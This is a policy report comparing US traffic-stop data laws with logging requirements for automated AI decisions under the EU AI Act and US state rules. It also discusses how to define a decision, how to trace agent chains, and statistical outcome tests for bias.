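# US traffic-stop data laws as a model for logging decisions made by AI systems

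## Traffic-stop records and the argument for copying them

Traffic-stop data laws are US state laws that require police officers to file a short record of every driver they pull over. The record gives the driver's race, usually along with the reason for the stop and its outcome. Police agencies send the records to a state office, and analysts search them for signs that officers treat some groups worse than others. The earliest of these laws date from 1999, and a little under half the states now have one.

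Traffic-stop data laws matter outside policing because companies and public bodies now let software make decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview. A legislature could require a record of each of those decisions too. Anyone drafting such a rule would benefit from studying the traffic-stop laws first, because states have had them for more than 25 years, in many versions, some of which work badly.

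### Why states began to record stops

A traffic stop usually begins when an officer sees a violation and makes the driver pull over. The Citizens League's *Stop Gap* (2025), a study of stop data in Minnesota, sorts violations into two kinds. Moving violations, such as speeding or running a red light, endanger other people. Non-moving violations include a broken tail light or an object hanging from the mirror. Most regular drivers will commit one or the other before long, so an officer on patrol has far more drivers to choose from than time to stop them.

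Some officers make pretextual stops, pulling a car over for a traffic violation in order to look for evidence of a different crime. The Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that such a stop is lawful if the officer has good grounds to believe the driver broke a traffic law, whatever the real motive. A driver who suspects that race was the motive therefore has little basis for challenging the stop.

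*Collecting, Analyzing, and Responding to Stop Data* (Pryor, Goff and colleagues, 2020), a guidebook for police and governments, cites research going back to the 1990s that found officers stopped non-white people at significantly higher rates than white people. Concern grew as police came to rely on traffic stops during the War on Drugs, and the phrase "driving while Black" entered common use. The Policing Project's overview of the guidebook argues for regulation because officers can use stops as a pretext, and such broad discretion needs oversight informed by data.

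North Carolina's legislature passed a traffic-stop data law in April 1999. According to the North Carolina State Bureau of Investigation's *Traffic Stop Statistics*, state officers had to start recording stops on January 1, 2000, and two years later the requirement was extended to all 100 county sheriffs' offices and almost every police department. Connecticut also passed its law in 1999. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Use Data To Wrestle With Racial Profiling* (2000), Kansas, Missouri, Tennessee and Washington followed in 2000, and by a conservative estimate at least 300 police agencies were already collecting data without a mandate. Critics complained at the time that the paperwork kept officers from fighting crime.

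### How many states have a law

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the statistical agency of the US Department of Justice, tracked the early growth of traffic-stop records by asking the 49 state police agencies that patrol highways what their officers wrote down. Strom and Durose's *Traffic Stop Data Collection Policies for State Police, 1999* (2000) counted nine agencies that recorded demographic details at every stop. Hickman's *Traffic Stop Data Collection Policies for State Police, 2004* (2005) used those nine as the baseline for agencies recording race or ethnicity, and counted 16 in 2001 and 22 in 2004.

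These figures count agencies, not laws. Six of the 22 agencies were acting only on an internal policy, which an agency can drop at any time. Of the 20 agencies that did not record drivers' race in 2004, 14 had reported collecting such data three years earlier.

Counts of states that require traffic-stop data vary with which laws are included. The Policing Project's 2019 survey, *It's time to start collecting stop data*, found that 19 states required a record of nearly every stop that officers initiate. Alabama and Florida required records for only a few kinds of stop, and the other 29 states had no such law. Streetsblog NYC's *New agency report suggests 10 recommendations to reach traffic safety equity* (2021) put the number at 25. The Citizens League, using a tally by the National Conference of State Legislatures, lists 23 states and the District of Columbia.

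That last list is the most recent, but it needs correcting. It includes Alabama and Florida, which have only partial laws, and North Carolina, which has since repealed its own. It omits Maine, where officers have recorded stops since July 2024, and Pennsylvania, whose new law, as *Gov. Shapiro Signs Law Allowing Cops To Ticket Distracted Drivers* (2024) reported, was an amendment to a bill on mobile phones. With these corrections, about 24 states have some requirement in late 2026 and about 22 have a broad one, plus the District of Columbia. These figures are approximate because other states may have changed their laws since the list was compiled.

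North Carolina, one of the first states to require traffic-stop data collection, repealed its requirement in the 2026 budget, which the governor signed on July 7. The repeal ends the statewide series after 26 years. The UNC School of Government's *Things You Might Have Missed in the Budget* (2026) notes that the data were of great interest to researchers and that compliance burdened officers. Some agencies told the school they were happy to be free of the task. Others plan to keep recording stops because they find the data useful for managing their own officers.

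### What goes into a stop record

A stop record is the entry an officer files about one stop. Hickman's survey gives a fair idea of what these records usually contain. Of the 29 state agencies that recorded race at some or all stops in 2004, 27 also recorded the enforcement action, 24 recorded the officer's identity, and 24 recorded the date, time and place. The reason for the stop was recorded by 23 agencies, whether there was a search by 23, and the use of force by only 11. Officers in 24 of the agencies filled in a paper form at the roadside.

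The states have since come to collect very different data. In the Policing Project's survey, Montana, South Carolina and Washington collected nothing about the stop itself or its results, while California collected the most. The table compares California with Illinois and Maine. The ACLU of Illinois' *Traffic Stop Data Collection* lists the Illinois fields, and the Maine Office of the Attorney General's *Profiling & Traffic Stop Data Collection* (2026) describes Maine's.

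| | California | Illinois | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Perceived race, age, gender, disability, English fluency, sexual orientation, housing status | Race and gender | Perceived race, colour, ethnicity, gender, age |
| Stop | Reason, from a list of ten; duration | Reason; date, time and place; make and year of vehicle | Reason; date, time and place |
| Search | Basis for the search; contraband found; property seized | Consent search requested or conducted; dog sniff; kind of contraband found | Yes or no |
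| Result | All actions taken, including force | Result of stop | Arrest, summons, citation, warning or no action |
| Officer | ID number, assignment, years of experience | Name and badge number | Not on the list |
| Pedestrian stops | Covered | Covered since 2016 | Not covered |

The choice of fields settles what anyone can later ask of the data. A Maine record shows that an officer searched a car, but apart from a free-text box it has no place to say whether the search found anything. Analysts there cannot separate productive searches from fruitless ones. Nor can they tell whether a disparity comes from a whole department or from three of its officers, because the record does not identify the officer. (The Policing Project names only California, Connecticut, Kansas and North Carolina as states that collect officer information. That is hard to square with the badge numbers on the ACLU's list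 for Illinois, so its count may be one state short.)

WVTF's *After police reforms Virginia traffic stops increase* (2026) notes that Virginia's data do not include the written narratives in which officers give their legal justification for a stop. An analyst therefore has a category for the stop but lacks the explanation a judge would want.

### From the roadside to the analyst

Suppose an officer in Illinois stops a driver for a broken tail light. The officer completes the form and files it with the police department, which sends its records to the Illinois Department of Transportation once a year. Outside statisticians then analyze the records. In May 2024, they produced tables for 806 police agencies and invited the agencies to comment, according to the transportation department's *2023 Illinois Traffic Stop Study*. The findings must reach the governor, the legislature, an oversight board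 on racial profiling and every police agency by July 1.

In California the same record would go to the state Department of Justice, through a database that Police Magazine calls the Stop Data Collection System. Researchers in the department prepare the figures for the Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board, whose members include police chiefs, a public defender, clergy and academics. The board's *Annual Report 2026* covers 5,065,428 stops by 533 agencies in 2024. Traffic violations prompted 84% of the stops. The number of agencies changes from year to year, partly because some very small ones make no stops and others miss the deadline.

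Connecticut's Office of Policy and Management, which also prepares the state budget, receives the state's traffic-stop records, and researchers at a public university analyze them one police department at a time. Northeastern Global News presented the state as a model in *Why Connecticut is a model for reducing racial disparities in traffic stops* (2024).

Maine copied the university arrangement but had trouble collecting the data. Its police agencies use three different software systems, and some still write paper citations. For the most common system, eCitation, the state worked with the vendor to extract the required fields automatically, with no extra work for officers. Other agencies were supposed to upload files through a web portal, but the state abandoned two designs for it and in January 2026 was still taking submissions by email, many of them in the wrong format. The analysts therefore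 used only eCitation records, which covered 186,485 stops from 90 of the state's 140 agencies. Several of the missing agencies serve the more racially diverse parts of Maine, which weakens the study of racial profiling. The analysis itself was cheap, at $129,914 for a two-and-a-half-year contract with the university.

Pennsylvania's law covers the State Police and an estimated 452 local departments, but it exempts their data from the state's public-records law, as Spotlight PA's *Race data from traffic stops by State Police* explains. The public gets an annual report, which the State Police or a contractor will write, but not record-level data, meaning a file with one row per stop. Craig Staudenmaier, a lawyer who specialises in public information, objected that people should be able to draw their own conclusions from the data without an agency spoon-feeding them. He has a point, because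 an outsider who receives only totals may be able to check the arithmetic but cannot investigate questions that the agency overlooked or chose not to ask.

### Stops that the laws leave out

Even the broad laws have limits. The Policing Project found only three states that required records of all pedestrian stops as well as all vehicle stops: California, Illinois and Oregon. Pennsylvania exempts departments that serve fewer than 5,000 people, and its statute, as FindLaw prints it, covers only "self-initiated" stops, which officers decide to make themselves. California, by contrast, also counts stops that follow a call from the public, which make up about 9% of its total. North Carolina's old law exempted drink-driving checkpoints and other roadblocks, according to the state General Assembly's summary of the *2026 Appropriations Act* (2026).

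Leaving out checkpoints and calls for service makes some sense, because the laws exist to check officers' discretion, and an officer who stops every tenth car, or the car a caller described, exercises less of it. The exemption for small towns is harder to defend on those grounds.

Alabama's laws show how covering too few stops can make traffic-stop records less useful. Four statutes require officers to record stops of members of minority groups, and only for certain violations, such as texting or having an unbelted passenger. Without records of other drivers stopped for the same violations, nobody can work out whether minority drivers make up an unusual share of those stopped. Similarly, an employer that logged only the women its software rejected could not work out whether women made up an unusual share of rejections.

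### The Stanford archive

No federal agency gathers stop records nationally. The nearest thing to a national collection is the Stanford Open Policing Project, built by academics and journalists. According to the Computational Policy Lab's *Open Policing Project*, the team worked with the journalism group Big Local News to file hundreds of public-records requests, and obtained over 200 million stop records from dozens of cities and states. In 2020 the team published an analysis of nearly 100 million of them.

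The Stanford team also had to standardise the files it obtained. Pryor and colleagues complain that many agencies store stop data in ways that make this difficult or impossible. One department's spreadsheet may have a column for searches, while another's records them as a code in a list of results. The team converted the files to a common format, so that an analyst could run the same analysis on many agencies' data at once, and released the data with tutorials and code. Journalists and other researchers have since used the archive.

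This project depended on two conditions, neither of which is guaranteed elsewhere. The records already existed, in many places because a law required them, and the police are public bodies, so their files were open to public-records requests. Where a legislature has closed such files to these requests, as Pennsylvania's has, a similar project could not get the records by requesting them.

### From officers to software

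Suppose a retailer receives 4,000 applications for warehouse jobs. It pays for a program, built by another company, that scores each application from 0 to 100 and rejects everyone below 60. Each rejection is an automated decision, meaning a result that software produces wholly or largely on its own and that affects a particular person. The company that built the program is the provider, and the retailer, which uses it to make decisions, is the deployer. The program might save an entry for each applicant with the date, the job, the software version, the information it read, the score and the result. Such an entry is a decision record, the counterpart of a stop record.

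Most fields in a traffic-stop record have a close equivalent in a log of AI decisions. The log would record the score and the inputs behind it in place of the reason for the stop, and the program's version number in place of the officer's badge number. Race is harder to record, because an officer can see the driver and write down an impression, whereas a screening program may never receive the applicant's race in any form.

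The argument for using the police laws as a precedent can be stated as four premises and a conclusion. The premises come from the case that Pryor and colleagues and the Policing Project make about police, but the application to AI systems is original to this report.

1. The decisions are very numerous.
2. Each one is hard to judge alone.
3. Unfair patterns show only when someone examines many decisions together.
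4. The decision-maker holds the records.
5. Therefore the law should require the decision-maker to record every decision in a set form and to disclose the records to outside analysts.

Police in the United States pull over at least 50,000 drivers a day, according to the Policing Project, and a popular screening program could plausibly match that number. But a small deployer that rejects 30 applicants a year will never produce enough records to reveal a pattern, though its provider, which serves many deployers, might. This is a reason to put at least some of the duty on providers. The police laws offer little guidance here, because the officer who makes a stop and the agency that reports it belong to the same organisation.

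Judging one decision alone is difficult in both settings, but not in the same way. When an officer stops a Black driver for going nine miles an hour over the limit, the stop is lawful. The driver wants to know whether the officer would have let a white driver go, and no single record can show that. A rejected applicant is in much the same position, except that someone who has the program and the stored application can run the case again with one entry changed and see whether the score moves. Nobody can run this test, called a replay, on an officer. It weakens the second premise for anyone with access to the program, and it gives a decision record a use that a stop record never had.

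Bulk records can show a disparity without showing its cause. Virginia's Department of Criminal Justice Services warns, in a 2024 report quoted by WVTF, that its data omit many factors that influence racial patterns in traffic enforcement. A disparity in the totals is a reason to look further, but it may have an innocent explanation. I see no reason to expect software to be different. A program that rejects more women than men may be penalising women or responding to a difference in applicants' experience.

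The premise about who holds the records is stronger for companies than for police. Minnesota has no stop-data law, yet the Citizens League found that 24% of the jurisdictions it sampled published some stop data online, and anyone may request what the others have collected. A private company ordinarily has no duty to share its decision records with outsiders, so if it doesn't volunteer them, outsiders will see them only if the law requires it.

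Cost is a much weaker objection to logging when software makes the decisions than it was in North Carolina, where it helped to end the programme. Software can write its own log, as eCitation very nearly does in Maine, so no officer has to stop work to fill in a form. The remaining costs are those of agreeing on a format, storing the data safely and paying someone to analyse them.

Even so, the conclusion follows from the four premises only if the records are also complete and accurate enough to reveal the pattern. The decision-maker's control of the records therefore counts against the scheme as well as for it. Stop-data laws require police to write the records used to scrutinize them. Chicago police made stops that never reached the state's files, and auditors in Connecticut could not match many reported tickets to court records.

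## What AI laws require companies to log

The European Union's AI Act is the nearest thing to a stop-data law for software. Passed in 2024, it sets the strictest rules for the AI systems most likely to harm people, and it requires some of those systems to keep logs automatically. But the logs stay with the companies that make or use the software, and no state office collects them for outside analysts. To see a company's logs, European researchers would have to rely on a regulator requesting them and then wanting help reading them.

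### Which systems must keep logs

The logging duty covers only "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, regulated under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. It can also be high-risk because of how people use it. Annex III lists these uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) quotes the recruitment entry in full. The entry covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers a program that scores applicants for warehouse jobs.

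Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may decide for itself that its Annex III system is not high-risk if, for example, the system performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for somebody else's assessment. The provider must write down its reasons, register the system and show the reasons to a regulator on request.

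The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means evaluating them by automatically processing their personal data. A program that scores job applicants does this. But a separate program that only converts CVs into a standard form might qualify, and then nobody would have to log what it did, even if it left out half of someone's work history.

### What the logs must contain

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their life. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and major changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. For most systems, the article does not list the fields to record, as Illinois does for its police, or require an entry for each person affected.

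Remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, is the only use with a minimum list of what to log. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Companies don't have to record faces that produced no match. An analyst with only the minimum log therefore could not calculate what share of the people scanned the system matched, or whether that share differed between groups.

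Spain's AI supervisor has issued guidance to try to fill the gap. AESIA (2025) suggests recording the model's version and settings, its inputs and outputs, and the time of each action. For a system that helps to choose employees for promotion, its example adds the candidates' profiles, their scores, the decision, the justification and the person who took each action, which is very close to a decision record. But the guide is not binding, and AESIA tells each organisation to work out its own needs. Two companies could follow it and still produce logs that nobody can combine, which was the Stanford team's problem with police spreadsheets. European and international standards for AI logging were still in preparation when AESIA wrote.

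An analyst looking for racial bias would also need to know applicants' ethnicity. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, lets companies process such data in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. A company that does so may not share the data with anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Stop-data laws, by contrast, require police to record race so that outsiders can use the data.

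### How long companies keep them, and who can ask

Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Deployers have the same minimum, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Both duties cover only logs that the company controls. If the provider runs the software on its own servers, an employer that uses it may hold no logs. The system may also use a language model belonging to a third company, which is not the provider of the hiring system. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank, warn that companies building on other firms' models can struggle to get the technical information they need to show compliance.

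Six months is short for statistical work. If analysts studied the logs once a year, as they do with stop records in Illinois, a company that deleted each entry after six months would have little left from the first half of the year.

National regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces them instead when one company has built both the general-purpose model and the system that runs on it, or when the system belongs to a very large online platform, with some exceptions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, allows the office's officials to enter a company's premises, copy its records, demand access to the AI system and order the company to retain data. Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documentation, but they must ask the market surveillance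 authority for it unless another law lets them ask the company directly. The authority can get the documentation from the company if necessary.

So a regulator that suspects a hiring system of bias has plenty of ways to get at the logs. What the Act lacks is a routine delivery of them. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, and confidentiality rules limit what any authority can pass on. It may appoint outside experts to assist it, which is as close as the Act comes to the university researchers who analyze stops in Connecticut and Maine. (A separate EU law gives vetted researchers some access to data from the largest online platforms.)

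Providers must report serious incidents without waiting for a request. These include deaths, serious damage, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a discriminatory hiring system could qualify. Someone would have to notice the discrimination before it could be reported. Providers must collect and analyze data on how their systems perform after sale, but they choose how to analyze it.

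### What the rejected applicant gets

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, except those for critical infrastructure, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough to let people challenge the result.

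This could help an applicant whose CV the software misread. It will not help her much with discrimination, because she cannot detect it from her own result alone and the article gives her no right to see anyone else's.

### New dates, and the systems that may escape

The logging duties for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to December 2, 2027. Systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law have until August 2, 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that did not yet exist.

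Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, was not postponed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) concludes that people have had this right since August 2026, while the logs that could support an explanation are not compulsory until 16 months later. However, the postponement also covers Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that the right to an explanation does not apply until then.

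Older AI systems may never have to comply with the logging rules. Under Article 111 of the European Union's AI Act, as amended, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market at the new dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A stop-data law drafted the same way would have exempted every officer hired before it took effect. According to a recital, which is an explanatory passage without binding force, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before those dates may keep selling others of the same design without complying. On this reading, a provider could sell its scoring program to one shop in November 2027 and to a thousand employers in 2028, and none of the thousand would have to keep logs.

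In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring system, for example, "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, thought the Act's delay would encourage companies to launch their riskiest products early.

How many systems escape the Act depends on what counts as a significant change, which the amendments do not define, according to the law firm Cobalt. Software changes far more often than most regulated products, so many systems may lose their exemption fairly quickly. Replacing the underlying model looks like a significant change of design, but retraining the same model on last month's applications is harder to classify. A provider that wants to avoid the Act now has a reason to keep an old design unchanged.

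Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities get no permanent exemption and must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. For outside scrutiny this is backwards, because public bodies are often already subject to freedom-of-information laws and private employers ordinarily are not.

### The United States at the end of 2026

No general federal law requires American companies to log their automated decisions. California comes closest, but only for employment. Regulations from its Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the inputs and outputs of automated decision systems for four years, eight times the European minimum. These records cover individual decisions, but they stay with the employer until a complaint or lawsuit leads to their disclosure.

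The California Privacy Protection Agency has separate rules that also cover decisions about lending, housing, education and health care. Companies already using automated decision-making for these purposes have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They must tell people about the technology in advance, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how it produced their result. A company would struggle to explain a result without a record of it, so the rules imply that companies must keep some record of each decision. The agency receives only summary information about companies' risk assessments.

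Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law relies on notices to the people affected, whereas the old one relied on impact assessments and on reports to the attorney general when a company discovered discrimination. The new law appears to require companies to keep records that prove they complied, but not a log of every decision. It does not require them to send decision data to the state regularly.

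The bills in Congress most relevant to decisions about individuals would not create such a transfer either. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, reintroduced in 2025, would have large companies assess the systems they use for important decisions and send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from the same year, would have companies report the total number of jobs they cut because of AI. California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, already requires developers of those models to report critical safety incidents, but it does not cover decisions about who gets a job or a loan.

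### What counts as one decision

An automated decision is harder to identify than a traffic stop, which has a fairly clear beginning and end. Software often produces something less than a decision, such as a score. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a fraudulent payment that a fraud model scores at 0.72. The company approves it because it reviews only payments that score 0.75 or more. The mistake might lie in the score or in the threshold. A log that records only "approved" would not help anyone tell which, and a log limited to the payments the company stopped would omit this one. In hiring, the provider might set the score and the employer the cut-off, so a log without these details would also hide which company was responsible.

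The laws differ on decisions in which a person accepts the software's recommendation. California's privacy rules treat a decision as automated only when the technology replaces human judgement or comes close to it. A company can therefore stay outside them if a person who understands the output considers it alongside other information and has the authority to overrule it. Article 86 is wider, since it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the system's output. Regulators will struggle to apply California's test from records alone. Solozobov concedes that a log cannot show whether a human review was real, although 700 approvals in four minutes would strongly suggest that it was not.

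The choice of definition can change what an analyst finds. Suppose an employer receives 4,000 applications, half of them from women. One model ranks all the applicants and passes the top 1,000 to a second model, which checks them against the job requirements and recommends interviewing 300 and rejecting the other 700. A recruiter reviews and accepts all 1,000 recommendations. One applicant, Ana, ranks 640th, and the second model recommends rejecting her.

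Suppose also that the ranking model passes 400 women and 600 men, and the second model picks 150 of each for interview. The table shows what a company would log under each of three definitions of a decision.

| A decision is... | Ana's entries | Entries in the log | What it shows about women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any output of a model about an applicant | Two: ranked 640th; rejection recommended | 5,000 | Ranking passed 20% of women and 30% of men; the second model then passed 37.5% of those women and 25% of those men |
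| The final result for an applicant | One: rejected | 4,000 | 7.5% of women and 7.5% of men got an interview |
| A final result that no human reviewed | None | 3,000 | The ranking model rejected 1,600 women and 1,400 men |

The log of final results looks fair because the second model happened to cancel out the disparity in the first. Those balanced results don't help the women whom the ranking model turned away, and they may not be a defence in an American court. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not excuse a discriminatory promotion test by pointing to balanced results at the end of the process.

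The log of unreviewed results is worse. It contains only rejections, so an analyst cannot calculate a rejection rate for either sex. Alabama's stop-data laws have the same flaw. The log also omits Ana, and her employer could keep any applicant out of it by having a recruiter click "accept".

Logging every output preserves the most information but makes it easy to count people twice, since the log has 5,000 entries for 4,000 people. It also requires deciding which intermediate outputs to include. The hiring process that Punzi and colleagues describe has five stages, in which software extracts the text of a CV, converts it into numbers, scores it and draws up a shortlist before a person decides. The best rule is probably one entry for each applicant's final result, with every score, recommendation and human action attached to it. The AI Act refers only to "events", so it does not specify what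 each entry should cover.

### Chains of agents

The unit is even harder to define for AI agents. An agent is a program that works towards a goal in several steps, choosing each step as it goes and often using other software or agents. One agent might look up Ana's previous jobs, another compare them with the advertisement, and a third send the rejection. In an international statement on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents, but say that ways of governing agents are only beginning to emerge.

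Solozobov designed a template for decision records with six groups of fields and compared four kinds of decision system against it. Systems that follow fixed rules could fill five of the six groups without extra work, while agents could not completely fill any. Solozobov scored the systems by reasoning, without testing working systems, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The explanation for the agents' result is more persuasive. An agent's decision is spread over many steps, the evidence is held in several companies' systems, and it is unclear who is responsible for the whole decision.

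Replaying the chain with one step changed can mislead an investigator, as Mahale shows with an artificial chain of four steps. One step retrieves a value, either 0 or 1. The last step acts on that value, copying it correctly nine times out of ten. The other two steps do nothing. The result is the average of the retrieved value and the last step's output.

In Mahale's main example, the retrieval found a 1, the last step copied it, and the result was 1. Rerunning the retrieval and the last step lowered the result by 0.5 on average. Rerunning from the first step, which had done nothing, lowered it by the same amount, because every later step, including the retrieval, could then turn out differently. An investigator using this method would therefore wrongly blame the first step.

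Repeating the later steps with their original random draws fixes this. The idle steps then show an effect of exactly zero, and the retrieval still shows 0.5. But this works only if the log includes those draws. Even then, it fails in about one run in ten, when the last step miscopies, the two influences on the result cancel out, and the retrieval looks idle too.

Investigators must also decide what they mean by the responsible step. It was the final action in all 60 runs of the chain when defined as the last step that could still change the result, but the retrieval in 52 runs when defined as the step whose own choice made the most difference. Both definitions are reasonable, and Mahale notes that the records required by the AI Act would not show which one a company had used. The chain is a toy example, and Mahale has not yet run the planned experiment on a live system, so nobody knows how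 often real agents behave this way.

Still, if the two steps belonged to different companies, the choice of rule would determine which company was blamed for Ana's rejection. A logging law would work better if it required companies to record each step's input, output, software version and random draws, rather than only their own judgment of which step was at fault.

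## Outcome fields and the tests they make possible

An outcome field records what came of a decision, such as whether a search found contraband or a borrower repaid. A log can cover every step of a decision and still omit this. Only some states collect outcomes, so traffic-stop data show fairly clearly what analysts lose without them.

### What a search rate leaves open

Suppose officers search 4% of the Black drivers they stop and 2% of the white drivers. They may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence, or they may be applying the same standard to everyone and the Black drivers they stopped were carrying contraband more often. However many stops are recorded, an analyst can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what the searches found. A lender's log has the same weakness if it records approvals and rejections but not repayments.

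Many police files have this gap. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, an early version of the Stanford team's national study, listed which fields had entries for at least 70% of stops in the files of 31 state patrol agencies. Eleven files had no usable search field. Seventeen, including those eleven, had no usable contraband field, and they held about 67 million of the 136 million stops. The biggest file of all, with nearly 32 million stops in California, was one of them. (It ended in 2016, before California began collecting the fuller records it has now.)

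In the eleven states without search data, which included New Jersey and Tennessee, analysts could not compare search rates between groups. In California, Florida, Montana, Nebraska, Ohio and Virginia, they could compare search rates but could not test whether the searches were equally justified. Kher and Hardin (2026) note in *Measuring the Impact of Missingness in Traffic Stop Data* that most statistical models of discriminatory policing cannot be applied to a dataset with neither field.

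Even when a state records outcomes, the entries may be too unreliable to use. In the 2020 version of the national study, Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues discarded the contraband data from Arizona and Massachusetts because it looked untrustworthy.

An outcome may also be recorded accurately but linked to the wrong decision. The California Policy Lab's *Racial Disparities in Searches During Police Stops*, which covers 4.7 million stops in 2023, found that 27% of searches turned up contraband or evidence. But California officers search everyone they arrest, and the records don't show whether an item was found in the search that led to the arrest or in the one that followed it. The lab warns that 27% may therefore be too high for searches that came before an arrest. A lender would create the same problem if it logged "repaid" for a customer with three loans without recording which one she repaid.

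### The outcome test

In 1957, the economist Gary Becker proposed using outcomes to test for discrimination. He argued that if a bank's loans to minority borrowers are repaid more often than its loans to white borrowers, the bank is probably accepting only exceptionally safe minority applicants. For police searches, a lower success rate suggests discrimination, because people want loans but want to avoid being searched. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers are probably searching Black drivers on less evidence.

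In a simple model of a traffic stop, the officer estimates the chance, p, that the driver is carrying contraband, and searches if p is at or above a threshold, t. The search rate is the share of drivers with p of at least t, and the hit rate (the share of searches that find contraband) is the average p among those drivers. In this model, discrimination means using a lower t for one group.

Suppose officers make 100 searches of Black drivers and find contraband in 30 of them. They then lower the threshold for suspicion, but only for Black drivers. This leads to 50 more searches of less suspicious people, and only four of those searches find contraband. The hit rate for Black drivers therefore drops from 30% to about 23%.

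The outcome test looks for this drop by comparing hit rates between groups. Kher and Hardin write it as a subtraction:

P(contraband found | searched, Black) − P(contraband found | searched, white)

Each term is the probability that a search of a driver from that group finds contraband. A negative result counts as evidence of bias against Black drivers. The calculation needs only the driver's race, whether officers searched, and whether they found contraband. It does not require a list of everything the officer noticed or an estimate of who was on the road, which is the hardest part of judging stop rates.

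The test works only for searches that officers chose to make. Police procedure often requires them to search a car they impound or a person they arrest, and those searches don't show how much evidence an officer needs before deciding to search. Analysts try to exclude them, but can do so only if the record gives the type of search.

### What the national study found

For the 2020 study, the Stanford team analysed about 95 million stops made from 2011 to 2018 by 21 state patrols and 35 city departments. Only eight of the state patrols and six of the city departments had good enough data on location, searches and contraband for the tests on searches. The table gives the results, with every agency weighted equally.

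| | White drivers | Black drivers | Hispanic drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State patrols: share of stopped drivers searched | 1.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| State patrols: hit rate | 32.0% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
| City police: share of stopped drivers searched | 3.9% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| City police: hit rate | 18.2% | 13.9% | 11.0% |

Officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers about twice as often as white drivers. Searches of Hispanic drivers were clearly less successful, which suggests that officers required less evidence to search them. The results for Black drivers were less clear. Their average hit rates were lower than those of white drivers, but within individual counties or precincts, the two groups' rates were often similar.

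Outcome data also let researchers count searches that found no contraband. After Colorado and Washington legalised recreational marijuana at the end of 2012, officers there made about a third fewer of these searches. Searches fell for every group, but officers still searched Black and Hispanic drivers more often than white drivers. Twelve states that had not legalised recreational marijuana showed no similar drop.

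The decision to stop a driver has no obvious outcome to check, so the team tested it for racial bias by comparing stops in daylight with stops after dark, when officers have more trouble seeing a driver's race. Black drivers made up a smaller share of stops after dark, which suggests bias in whom officers stopped.

### Why hit rates can mislead

The outcome test can indicate bias where there is none. Suppose white drivers have either a 5% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 5% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell which drivers have the higher chance. The officers search everyone whose chance is above 10%, so their hit rate is 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. An analyst who saw only the hit rates would conclude that the officers searched Black drivers on weaker evidence, although they applied the same threshold to everyone.

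Comparing hit rates can also miss bias. Suppose half the Black drivers have a 20% chance of carrying contraband and half have an 80% chance, and officers search all of them. White drivers have either a 20% or a 50% chance, and officers search only those with a 50% chance. The hit rate is 50% for both groups, even though officers search Black drivers with a 20% chance and don't search white drivers with the same chance.

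Both mistakes happen because an officer's threshold affects only the borderline cases, but the hit rate averages over everyone the officer searched. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Search rates and the share of searches that find contraband do not always show which group officers are biased against, even when used together. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) constructs two situations with identical figures. In both, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. Both measures suggest bias against red drivers. In the first situation this is correct, because officers search red drivers who have at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband, but blue drivers only if the chance is at least 35%. In the second,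 the threshold is still 30% for red drivers but 25% for blue drivers, so the bias is against blue drivers.

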